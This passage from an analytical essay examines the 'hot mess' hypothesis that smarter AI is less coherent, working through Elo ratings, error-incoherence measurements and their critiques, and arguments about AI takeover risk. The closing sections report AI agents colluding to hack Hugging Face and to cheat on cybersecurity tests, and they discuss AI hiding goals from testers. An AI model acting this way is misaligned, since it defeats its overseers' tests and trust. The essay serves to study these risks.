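Sohl-Dickstein's most detailed proposal is to replace the sorted list with pairwise comparisons. A rater would see two entities, such as an ostrich and an ant, and say which is smarter. He would then turn the answers into Elo scores, a system best known from chess, as David Dohan, one of his participants, had suggested. If entities A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the expected share of raters who choose A is

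P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

Entities with equal scores should each receive half the votes. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and P is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so about 76% of raters would choose A. If A leads by 400 points, about 91% would.

Every entity can start with the same score. After each answer, A's score changes by K(S − P), where S is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise, P is the predicted probability that the rater would choose A, and K determines how large the changes are. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If K = 32 and A leads by 200 points, A gains about 8 points when a rater chooses it and loses about 24 when a rater chooses B, because a choice of B is less expected.

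A difference in Elo scores shows how strongly raters agree on the order of two entities. A difference in ranks doesn't show this, because an entity can rank ten places above another whether nearly everyone agrees with that order or only a slight majority does. If 40% of a large group put GPT-3 above the oak tree, as two of the five raters reportedly did in 2023, GPT-3 would score about 70 points below the tree, a gap small enough to show that opinion was divided. The gap also needn't depend on what else is in the list.

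Comparing every pair of 60 entities would take one rater almost five hours, at ten seconds for each of the 1,770 pairs. The 13 characters in the survey by Gray and colleagues make only 78 pairs, which one person can get through. For a larger set, raters can share the questions, and 36 people answering 50 each could cover every pair of the 60 entities once. Researchers can also leave some pairs out, because if raters have compared both an ostrich and a crow with an ant, their answers already give some information about how the ostrich compares with the crow.

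Sohl-Dickstein notes that each rater could then answer only about entities they know. Zoologists could compare animals, for example, and political scientists could compare governments. This would reduce the influence of vague reputation, but the researchers would still need people willing to compare an animal with a government. The formula uses only differences between scores, so without such comparisons, adding 500 points to every government's score would fit the answers equally well. Comparisons between categories were the least certain part of the 2023 results and would remain the hardest to settle.

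Pairwise answers can also reveal confusion that a sorted list can't. Most raters might judge an oak tree more coherent than an ant, an ant more coherent than GPT-3, and GPT-3 more coherent than an oak tree. A rater sorting a list can't express that circle. Elo scores can't represent it either, and the three entities would tie if the majorities were equally large. But the circle would be visible in the pairwise answers, and many such circles would suggest that raters were changing their interpretation of coherence from one pair to the next.

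### Measures that don't depend on opinion

Sohl-Dickstein would prefer objective measurements to the raters' judgments. His stand-ins for intelligence are training computation or parameter count for models, IQ for people, and relative brain size for other animals, but these have difficulties too.

The animal measure is not straightforward, because birds pack neurons much more tightly than primates do. AI Impacts considers neuron count a better guide to intelligence across species than relative brain size. In its data, the grey parrot has 1.6 billion neurons in a brain of about 9 grams, while the owl monkey has 1.5 billion in about 16 grams. Training computation is also an imperfect measure, since a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. For humans, IQ is hard to use because few famous people have published a reliable score.

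Coherence is harder to measure. For models that work in the same domain, Sohl-Dickstein proposes checking whether performance holds up when the task changes slightly or training uses a different random seed. He and his co-authors later took a related measurement of how much a language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

He would extend his resource measure for living things to organizations. An organization might be short of staff, money or time, and its incoherence would be the share of that resource it spends on anything not directly linked to its mission.

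Besides play, the cases Sohl-Dickstein finds unclear include sexual signaling in animals and fundraising in organizations. Suppose a charity's staff spend 60% of their time helping people, 25% raising money and 15% on internal disputes. Its incoherence is 15% if fundraising serves the mission and 40% if it doesn't. A researcher who expected large, clever organizations to be incoherent might be tempted to choose 40%, so the researcher's beliefs could replace the raters' as a source of bias. Preregistering the choices would help. Sohl-Dickstein hopes the effect will be large enough to hold under different choices, and says the research should test this.

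The measure also misses some of what he asked his raters to judge. The town council that keeps building and digging up its cycle path would count as perfectly coherent, because it spends its whole roads budget on roads. To detect the incoherence, someone would also have to check whether one year's spending undid the last.

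## What later measurements of language models add

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and compare the answers, which measures its consistency without relying on people's opinions. Hägele and colleagues did this in the 2026 paper that reuses the survey, to find out whether models fail in the same way each time, as a machine pursuing the wrong goal would, or in different ways. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were only sometimes less consistent in their errors than smaller ones.

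### How error-incoherence is calculated

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into squared bias and variance. Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes average out to zero.

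The Brier score, one of the paper's measures of error, adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one. For a question with four options, an answer is written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so choosing A scores 0 and choosing any other option scores 1 + 1 = 2.

A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its error is 2, all of it squared bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

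A second model chooses A half the time and otherwise spreads its choices evenly over B, C and D. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gives:

- Error: half of its answers score 2, so the average is 1.
- Squared bias: (1 − 1/2)² + 3(1/6)² = 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33.
- Variance: 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

Its error-incoherence is 0.67/1 = 0.67. The second model is right far more often than the first but has higher error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to describe what a model's errors are like separately from how many it makes.

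For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. On coding tasks, they replace the four numbers with a list showing whether the model's program passes each software test, and compare it with a list in which every test passes.

### Longer reasoning

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so none of these models is recent. They tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; SWE-bench, which requires fixing faults in real software; and safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples before each question, so some of the variance reflects sensitivity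 to those examples.

They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length or, in the coding tasks, with the number of actions. In one extreme case, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The researchers also found that raising the amount of reasoning allowed in the developer's settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning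 may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, rather than what made it go wrong.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' mistakes were more scattered on harder tasks. They could have found the opposite, because a hard question can have a tempting wrong answer that a model chooses every time. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post from February 2026, thought the result was obvious.

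This is their most consistent finding, but it does not test the survey's trend, because the survey compared different entities and this experiment compared one model's behavior on different questions. A carpenter may make more erratic mistakes on a staircase than on a shelf, but that does not mean good carpenters are more erratic than bad ones. The larger Qwen3 models also did not reason for noticeably longer than the smaller ones. The finding is relevant to the hot mess hypothesis only if one also predicts that people will give smarter models longer tasks.

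### Larger models

The comparison between larger and smaller models is closer to the survey, if size is a reasonable stand-in for intelligence, though Hägele and colleagues call it an imperfect one. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. They repeated the comparison with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and with small models they had trained themselves.

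| Models compared | Error-incoherence as size increased |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, easy MMLU questions | Fell |
| Qwen3, hardest MMLU questions | Stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Gemma 3, hardest MMLU questions | Rose slightly |
| Llama 3, hardest MMLU questions | Did not rise |
| Small models imitating an optimizer | Rose |

In the survey, by contrast, the more intelligent entities were judged less coherent in all three categories. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the measured results "mixed at best" and points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues write in one heading of their paper that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes" more incoherent, but in the caption to the main figure they write "often". In their revised blog post about the paper, they call the relationship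 "inconsistent", which fits the table best.

The small models showed the clearest increase in incoherence. Hägele and colleagues trained models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They let each model take 2,048 steps from many starting points, using its own predictions. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

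The critic replied that the smaller models missed the target because they couldn't reach it, not because they were aiming at a different one. That is a strong objection to treating their bias as a small-scale version of misalignment. The smaller models also tended to get stuck partway, which reduced their variance only because they had stopped moving.

### A share of the error is not an amount

The critic's more general complaint was that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A broken model that always gives the same output has an error-incoherence of 0, and the critic thought a rock would also count as extremely coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet its error-incoherence is close to 1. The critic asked why anyone should be reassured that such a model will not pursue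 a harmful goal.

One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but said error-incoherence is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock is supposed to do. He thought the nearly perfect model really would be reassuring, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from one occasion to the next. His conclusion follows if the measured errors are typical of the model's behavior. Replying to another commenter, the critic said a model hiding its goals could look friendly and "incoherent" during testing.

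Eight months later, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues found a more specific problem in the same data (*An Investigation of Model Coherence*, 2026). Most of the charts in Hägele and colleagues' paper use Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a measure based on logarithms, instead of the Brier score. To find the model's average answer, Hägele and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities it gives each option. In the comparisons between model sizes, each attempt was a single letter, so the options not chosen had a probability of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the calculation replaces it with about one in a trillion.

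This sharply reduces an option's weight for each attempt that doesn't choose it, so the most popular option dominates the average. With nine attempts, an option that leads by one vote gets more than 20 times the weight of its nearest rival. If the most popular answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and nearly all the error counts as variance, even if the model rarely gives a different answer.

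Graham and colleagues show this with invented votes on a three-option question. The last column applies the Brier score to the same votes.

| Votes for the correct answer | Votes for wrong answer 1 | Votes for wrong answer 2 | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

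The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each gives the same answer eight times out of nine. They differ only in whether that answer is right. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with both measures, but the Brier score has a milder form of the same problem. When a model's answers are split between the correct one and a single wrong one, its Brier error-incoherence equals the share that are correct, which is 8/9, or 0.89, in the first row.

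Graham and colleagues argue that the same problem affects whole sets of questions. In the size comparisons, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small and a large model each make ten attempts at ten questions:

- The small model gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions, which makes 50 errors. On the other five it is usually right but wrong three times in ten, which makes 15 more. Its error-incoherence is about 15/65 = 0.23.
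- The large model has learned to answer four of the first five questions perfectly, leaving 10 errors there. On the other five it is wrong two times in ten, which makes 10 more. Its error-incoherence is about 10/20 = 0.50.

The large model makes fewer errors and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence has doubled.

The arithmetic doesn't make an increase inevitable, since error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. To see whether larger models were really less consistent, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original answers:

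- how widely a model's answers are spread over the options;
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets wrong a question it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, where Hägele and colleagues had reported rising error-incoherence, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures. The same was true on GPQA.

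The finding about longer reasoning is better supported than the one about model size. As reasoning grew longer, models made more errors and a larger share of the error was due to variance, so the variance itself must have increased. Total error fell as models grew larger, so variance could make up a larger share of it even while decreasing.

### The survey under a new name

In the main figure of their 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues use three panels to illustrate that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. The survey is the middle panel, between the results for Qwen3 and those for small imitation optimizers. Defending the paper, one of them said that two of the three panels showed a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence and that only the Qwen3 panel was mixed. The survey was one of those two, so without it the figure would have had one clear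 result and one mixed one.

The survey fits in that figure only because they relabeled its reversed coherence ranks as error-incoherence, which the raters had not judged.

An agent can be coherent in the survey's sense but inconsistent between attempts, or the reverse. If the town council that keeps digging up its cycle path wants a permanent one, it fails in the same way each year, so its error-incoherence is 0. An archer whose arrows land evenly around the bullseye has an error-incoherence of 1, although she aims at the bullseye every time.

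Measuring error-incoherence also requires a correct result to compare the behavior with. A science question has one, but nobody has defined one for an oak tree or the US Congress. The researcher's reply about the rock therefore applies to much of the survey's list.

The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract used the term "incoherence" when the critic quoted it in February, but now uses "error-incoherence". In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that calling the measured quantity "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. He distinguished it from two other things people might mean by "coherence": how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another.

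The new term describes the experiments better because it makes clear that the measure concerns only errors. But it is a worse fit for the survey, since "incoherence" was at least the opposite of what the raters had judged. Hägele and colleagues refer to "error-incoherence as judged by human survey participants" in the main text, but they still write in the appendix that reversing the ranks gives "incoherence", so the relabeling looks more like an oversight than a considered claim about what the raters had in mind.

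### Consistent preferences and contradictory answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured something closer to the first part of the survey's question, which asked about a single fixed utility function. They gave language models thousands of choices between two outcomes and checked how well one set of utilities could account for each model's answers. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly. They found that preferences were highly consistent and that this consistency emerged as models became larger, the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis predicts.

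Graham and colleagues describe three studies from 2026 that complicate this result. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar made controlled changes to the options and found that models at every level of capability, after choosing A over B, often failed to choose an improved version of A over B. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values in a model's responses depend heavily on the task. Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences do not predict its behavior on real tasks. A utility function may therefore summarize a model's answers to one kind of question without determining its behavior elsewhere.

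Graham and colleagues also point out that a perfectly coherent agent may answer differently each time because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care which option it picks. In one of their examples, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell added a neutral option in 2025, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Sonnet 4 also had to pick one of the options in the question about disconnection, so its switching might have a similar explanation.

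Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model sorted the 20 answers into groups, separating answers that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The researchers then converted the group sizes into an effective number of positions. An even split between two positions counts as 2, and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2.

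The 16 standard chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. They seldom contradicted themselves, even though they had room to reason and answer in their own words. Graham and colleagues don't claim that this proves the models coherent. They chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, and many of the answers they considered clear are ones that developers train models to give.

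They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on a narrow set of examples. The version trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it described five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on individually harmless details that together match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

The insecure-code version had also become worse at school mathematics, falling from 94% to 78% on a standard test, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability. The Hitler version contradicted itself more than the original model despite scoring slightly higher on the test, at 95%. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on politically slanted answers about economics, which also made it less consistent. Mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data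 restored its consistency. They ran only a few such trials, but because all these versions started from the same model, the training examples evidently explain the differences in consistency, rather than model size or, in most cases, mathematical ability.

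## Whether the rankings say anything about AI risk

If the raters are right that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, Sohl-Dickstein concludes, then building very intelligent machines is unlikely to result in "superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal", and people should worry less about mistakes in an AI's values wiping out humanity. He also assumes that the trend continues beyond human intelligence and that less coherent machines are less dangerous. The rankings are not evidence for either assumption.

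### From the survey to the conclusion

He doesn't set out the inference as premises, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Among existing creatures, organizations and machines, the more intelligent ones tend to be less coherent.
2. This trend will continue in machines much more intelligent than any person.
3. A machine that incoherent can't pursue a goal with superhuman effectiveness.
4. So superintelligent machines probably won't pursue a wrong goal with superhuman effectiveness.

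Worrying less about extinction also requires that incoherent machines be unlikely to destroy humanity in some other way, such as by accident.

Sohl-Dickstein claims less than some of his critics suggest. He says that both kinds of misalignment carry risks, that improving alignment is important, and that his post is not an argument against working on it. He later wrote on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes is a worryingly plausible danger.

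His doubts about the usual story also don't depend entirely on the survey. He thinks a scenario built on a chain of untested assumptions is about as likely as any other such scenario. He lists several disasters that seem at least as plausible to him, including some in which the AI does what its owners want. In one, every side in a world war uses AI to aim weapons of mass destruction at civilians. In another, a state orders a well-aligned superintelligent AI to make everyone compliant forever.

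But some chains of assumptions are far more likely than others. Five independent steps that each have a 90% chance of being true have a 59% chance of all being true. If each has a 30% chance, the figure is about 0.2%. Judging the risk argument therefore requires examining each step, as he tries to do with coherence.

### People and amoebas

The pseudonymous writer gwern argued in a comment that the inference from the survey's data fails even if the trend is real. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post.

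According to gwern, the argument depends on the premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. This premise is false, since people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, even though amoebas behave more consistently than people do. He illustrated this by rewriting part of the post from the point of view of an amoeba, who reassures its fellows that a human told to maximize food production won't exterminate them with soap and pave the Earth with crops, because humans are too intelligent to be coherent.

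He adds that he has accidentally broken thermostats that were perfectly coherent in controlling temperature. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind people and often harm them. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly points out that humans decide what happens to trees even though humans, unlike trees, sabotage themselves.

These examples refute the premise as gwern states it, but Sohl-Dickstein never said that incoherent agents are harmless. Killing amoebas with bleach is a side effect of cleaning, which is closer to the industrial accidents he expects than to the deliberate conquest he doubts. Amoebas have also survived human hygiene well. The passenger pigeon is a better example for gwern, because American hunters wiped it out without any common plan to do so. An accident or side effect can evidently destroy a species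 if the agents causing it are powerful enough.

Deliberate harm doesn't seem to require supercoherence either. One reader suggests that if Congress, or a random person, had the power to achieve almost anything, they would probably still gather resources and stop others from interfering, despite being incoherent. Another commenter thinks that AI systems with a human level of coherence could take over the world. If so, the disaster in the four-step risk argument needs much less coherence than Sohl-Dickstein supposes.

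gwern also offers a weaker premise that might be true: a stronger agent that is less coherent is less likely to harm a weaker one than the difference in power alone would imply. He thinks this claims almost nothing, because it doesn't specify how much less likely, or how fast incoherence would have to grow to cancel out the growth in power.

He also suspects that estimates of an agent's power already allow for its incoherence. For example, someone who judges an army by the battles it has won has already counted the effect of its muddled orders, and would count it twice by marking the army down for them. The survey avoids this problem because the intelligence raters had to ignore how well an entity uses its abilities. But forecasts of what AI will be able to do often extrapolate from tasks that systems have completed, and those results already include the effects of any incoherence.

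### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein recognizes that more intelligent entities might be less coherent and still better at achieving their objectives. He suggests that, roughly,

effective capability = total capability × fraction of it applied coherently.

If a machine's total capability rises from 10 to 1,000 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its effective capability rises from 9 to 300. The improved machine misdirects most of its ability but is still 33 times as effective. The result depends on how steeply coherence falls:

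| Machine | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Improved, moderate loss of coherence | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Improved, severe loss | 1,000 | 0.009 | 9 |
| Improved, extreme loss | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

All three improved machines would rank above the original for intelligence and below it for coherence. Effective capability falls only if coherence shrinks by a larger factor than capability grows, and a ranking doesn't measure either factor. So even if accurate rankings showed a perfect inverse correlation between intelligence and coherence, smarter machines could still be far better at pursuing a wrong goal.

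A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests that small gains in intelligence may often make up for large losses in coherence, but calls this a hypothesis without evidence.

The formula may understate the importance of coherence in long plans. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. If a machine has a 1% chance each day of abandoning its goal, it has about a 2.6% chance of keeping that goal through a year-long plan. But a more capable machine might finish the plan in 30 days, and it would have about a 74% chance of keeping its goal that long.

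The formula also treats misdirected ability as having no effect. If all 700 units that the improved machine misdirects in the example worked against its goal, they would more than undo what the other 300 achieved. This possibility favors Sohl-Dickstein's argument, since his coherence question asked about self-undermining behavior. But misdirected effort can also harm bystanders, and the improved machine misdirects 700 units where the original misdirected only 1.

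gwern makes a related point about insurance. Suppose payouts on each policy average $100 with a standard deviation of $300, and the policies are independent. For 100 policies, the total averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. For 10,000 policies, it averages $1 million with a standard deviation of $30,000. The variation has fallen from 30% of the total to 3%, but in dollars it is ten times larger. In the same way, he argues, accidents caused by more powerful agents can become more destructive even if something else about those agents partly offsets their power.

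### What training and markets select for

Another commenter calls the product of intelligence and coherence the "general competence factor" and proposes substituting it for "intelligence" in the classic arguments about AI risk. The commenter thinks the arguments then survive the objection. Developers train AI systems to do useful work, which requires both ability and the consistency to apply it. A very incoherent system would struggle to take over the world, but also to compete with more coherent systems for customers.

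Suppose one system has a capability of 1,000 and a coherent fraction of 0.05, while another has a capability of 400 and a coherent fraction of 0.5. Multiplying the two numbers gives 50 for the first system and 200 for the second, so a company that wants its accounts done properly should buy the second, even though it is less intelligent. Even if most possible superintelligent machines were hopelessly incoherent, the ones people built and used in large numbers might not be.

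Like selection for fame, this could produce the trend in the survey. If systems survive only when their capability multiplied by their coherent fraction is at least 200, a system with a capability of 250 needs a coherent fraction of at least 0.8, while one with a capability of 1,000 needs only 0.2. All the survivors would be effective, including the less coherent ones.

Still, markets select for coherence on the tasks customers pay for. An assistant that reliably finishes a month's accounts needn't have any goal that lasts for years, let alone one its makers didn't intend. The commenter's argument gives reason to expect effective machines but doesn't show what they will try to achieve.

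Sohl-Dickstein says researchers can and should resolve the uncertainty by measuring effective capability directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has since done much of this measuring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), current AI agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. An agent that finishes such a task has applied enough of its ability toward one goal, however much it wasted along the way. This doesn't show whether the coherent fraction has risen or fallen, but effective capability matters more for the danger in question.

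### Beyond human intelligence

None of the 60 entities was a superintelligent machine, so the survey's trend would have to continue well outside the range it covered to apply to one. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that it might not, because sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behavior and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organizations with a mission.

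A commenter on the survey thought becoming more coherent would be easier for a machine than for a person, because hormones constantly alter what people want and evolution didn't make that system easy to modify, whereas engineers can change the machines they build. Another reader expected coherence to become a useful intermediate goal only at intelligence well above the human average, in which case ants and ordinary people would show no sign of it. The reader disliked this belief because it implied that no experiment possible at the time could settle the question.

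Becoming coherent also takes effort, which an intelligent agent might prefer to spend on its goals. The commenter who thought small gains in intelligence might offset large losses in coherence also makes this point, but adds that agents with more open-ended goals have more reason to become more coherent first. Suppose an agent with a coherent fraction of 0.3 can raise it to 0.6 by spending 100 days on nothing else. It will get more done this way only if the project lasts more than 200 days. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, forever, would therefore have a strong reason to improve its coherence first, and the argument about AI risk is mainly about machines of that kind.

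People might also make an AI more consistent by correcting its errors. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce inconsistency as averaging a model's answers does, although a machine acting in the real world often can't undo a step and try again. They conclude from their 2026 measurements that advanced AI will probably fail in inconsistent ways. One of the researchers later agreed, in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

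Sohl-Dickstein replies that a reversal of the trend would be a useful warning. If intelligence and coherence began to increase together, people should worry that the resulting systems might consistently pursue a wrong goal.

This warning sign is sensible to monitor but would be hard to interpret. By some measures it has already appeared, since Mazeika and colleagues found more consistent preferences in larger models, and Graham and colleagues found more consistent answers. Developers want their systems to become more reliable, so intelligence and coherence would also rise together if everything were going well. The sign might also never appear, because in the example above the machine became 33 times as effective while its coherence fell.

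### Whether incoherence would be obvious

Sohl-Dickstein sees one advantage in incoherent machines. A supercoherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests, and then act against people without warning. If machines are incoherent instead, he says, "this will be obvious at every stage of development."

He has a point about random failures. A machine that fails at random should be no more reliable during a test than in use, so testers can estimate how often it will fail. A machine that hides a goal may behave well only while people are watching.

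But random failures can be too rare to notice. Suppose a system does something senseless and harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If customers give the system a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. One reader also doubts that the incoherence of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, was obvious at every stage of its development.

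An AI system hiding its goals could look incoherent during testing, so incoherence wouldn't prove that it had no goals. Developers who notice incoherence may still release the system, because customers often find an unreliable product useful.

### An incident involving many AI agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concerns OpenAI agents that jointly hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, an aim OpenAI had not intended.

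One such case is enough to show that current AI agents can cooperate on an aim their makers didn't want, even if each agent is unreliable by itself. It can't show how often this happens or whether more intelligent agents do it more. Comparing agents by intelligence would require giving the same tests to less capable ones. Some of the test problems were impossible, which may have encouraged cheating. The investigators also relied on one of the models involved to analyze the records, and Mother Jones reports that they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

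There have been other incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Nobody can calculate a rate from that number without knowing how many tasks the agents performed in total. METR wants further investigation of the motives behind such behavior and how training produced them.

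Even so, the agents seem to have been trying to succeed on the tests, which is close to what OpenAI had asked of them. Hägele and colleagues treat badly specified goals as an exception to their forecast. They believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified, but worry that if developers train a model toward a poorly chosen objective, then as the model becomes more capable, most of its error will come from consistently pursuing that objective. The 2023 survey has little bearing on this danger, because Sohl-Dickstein told the coherence raters to ignore how the models behaved in training.
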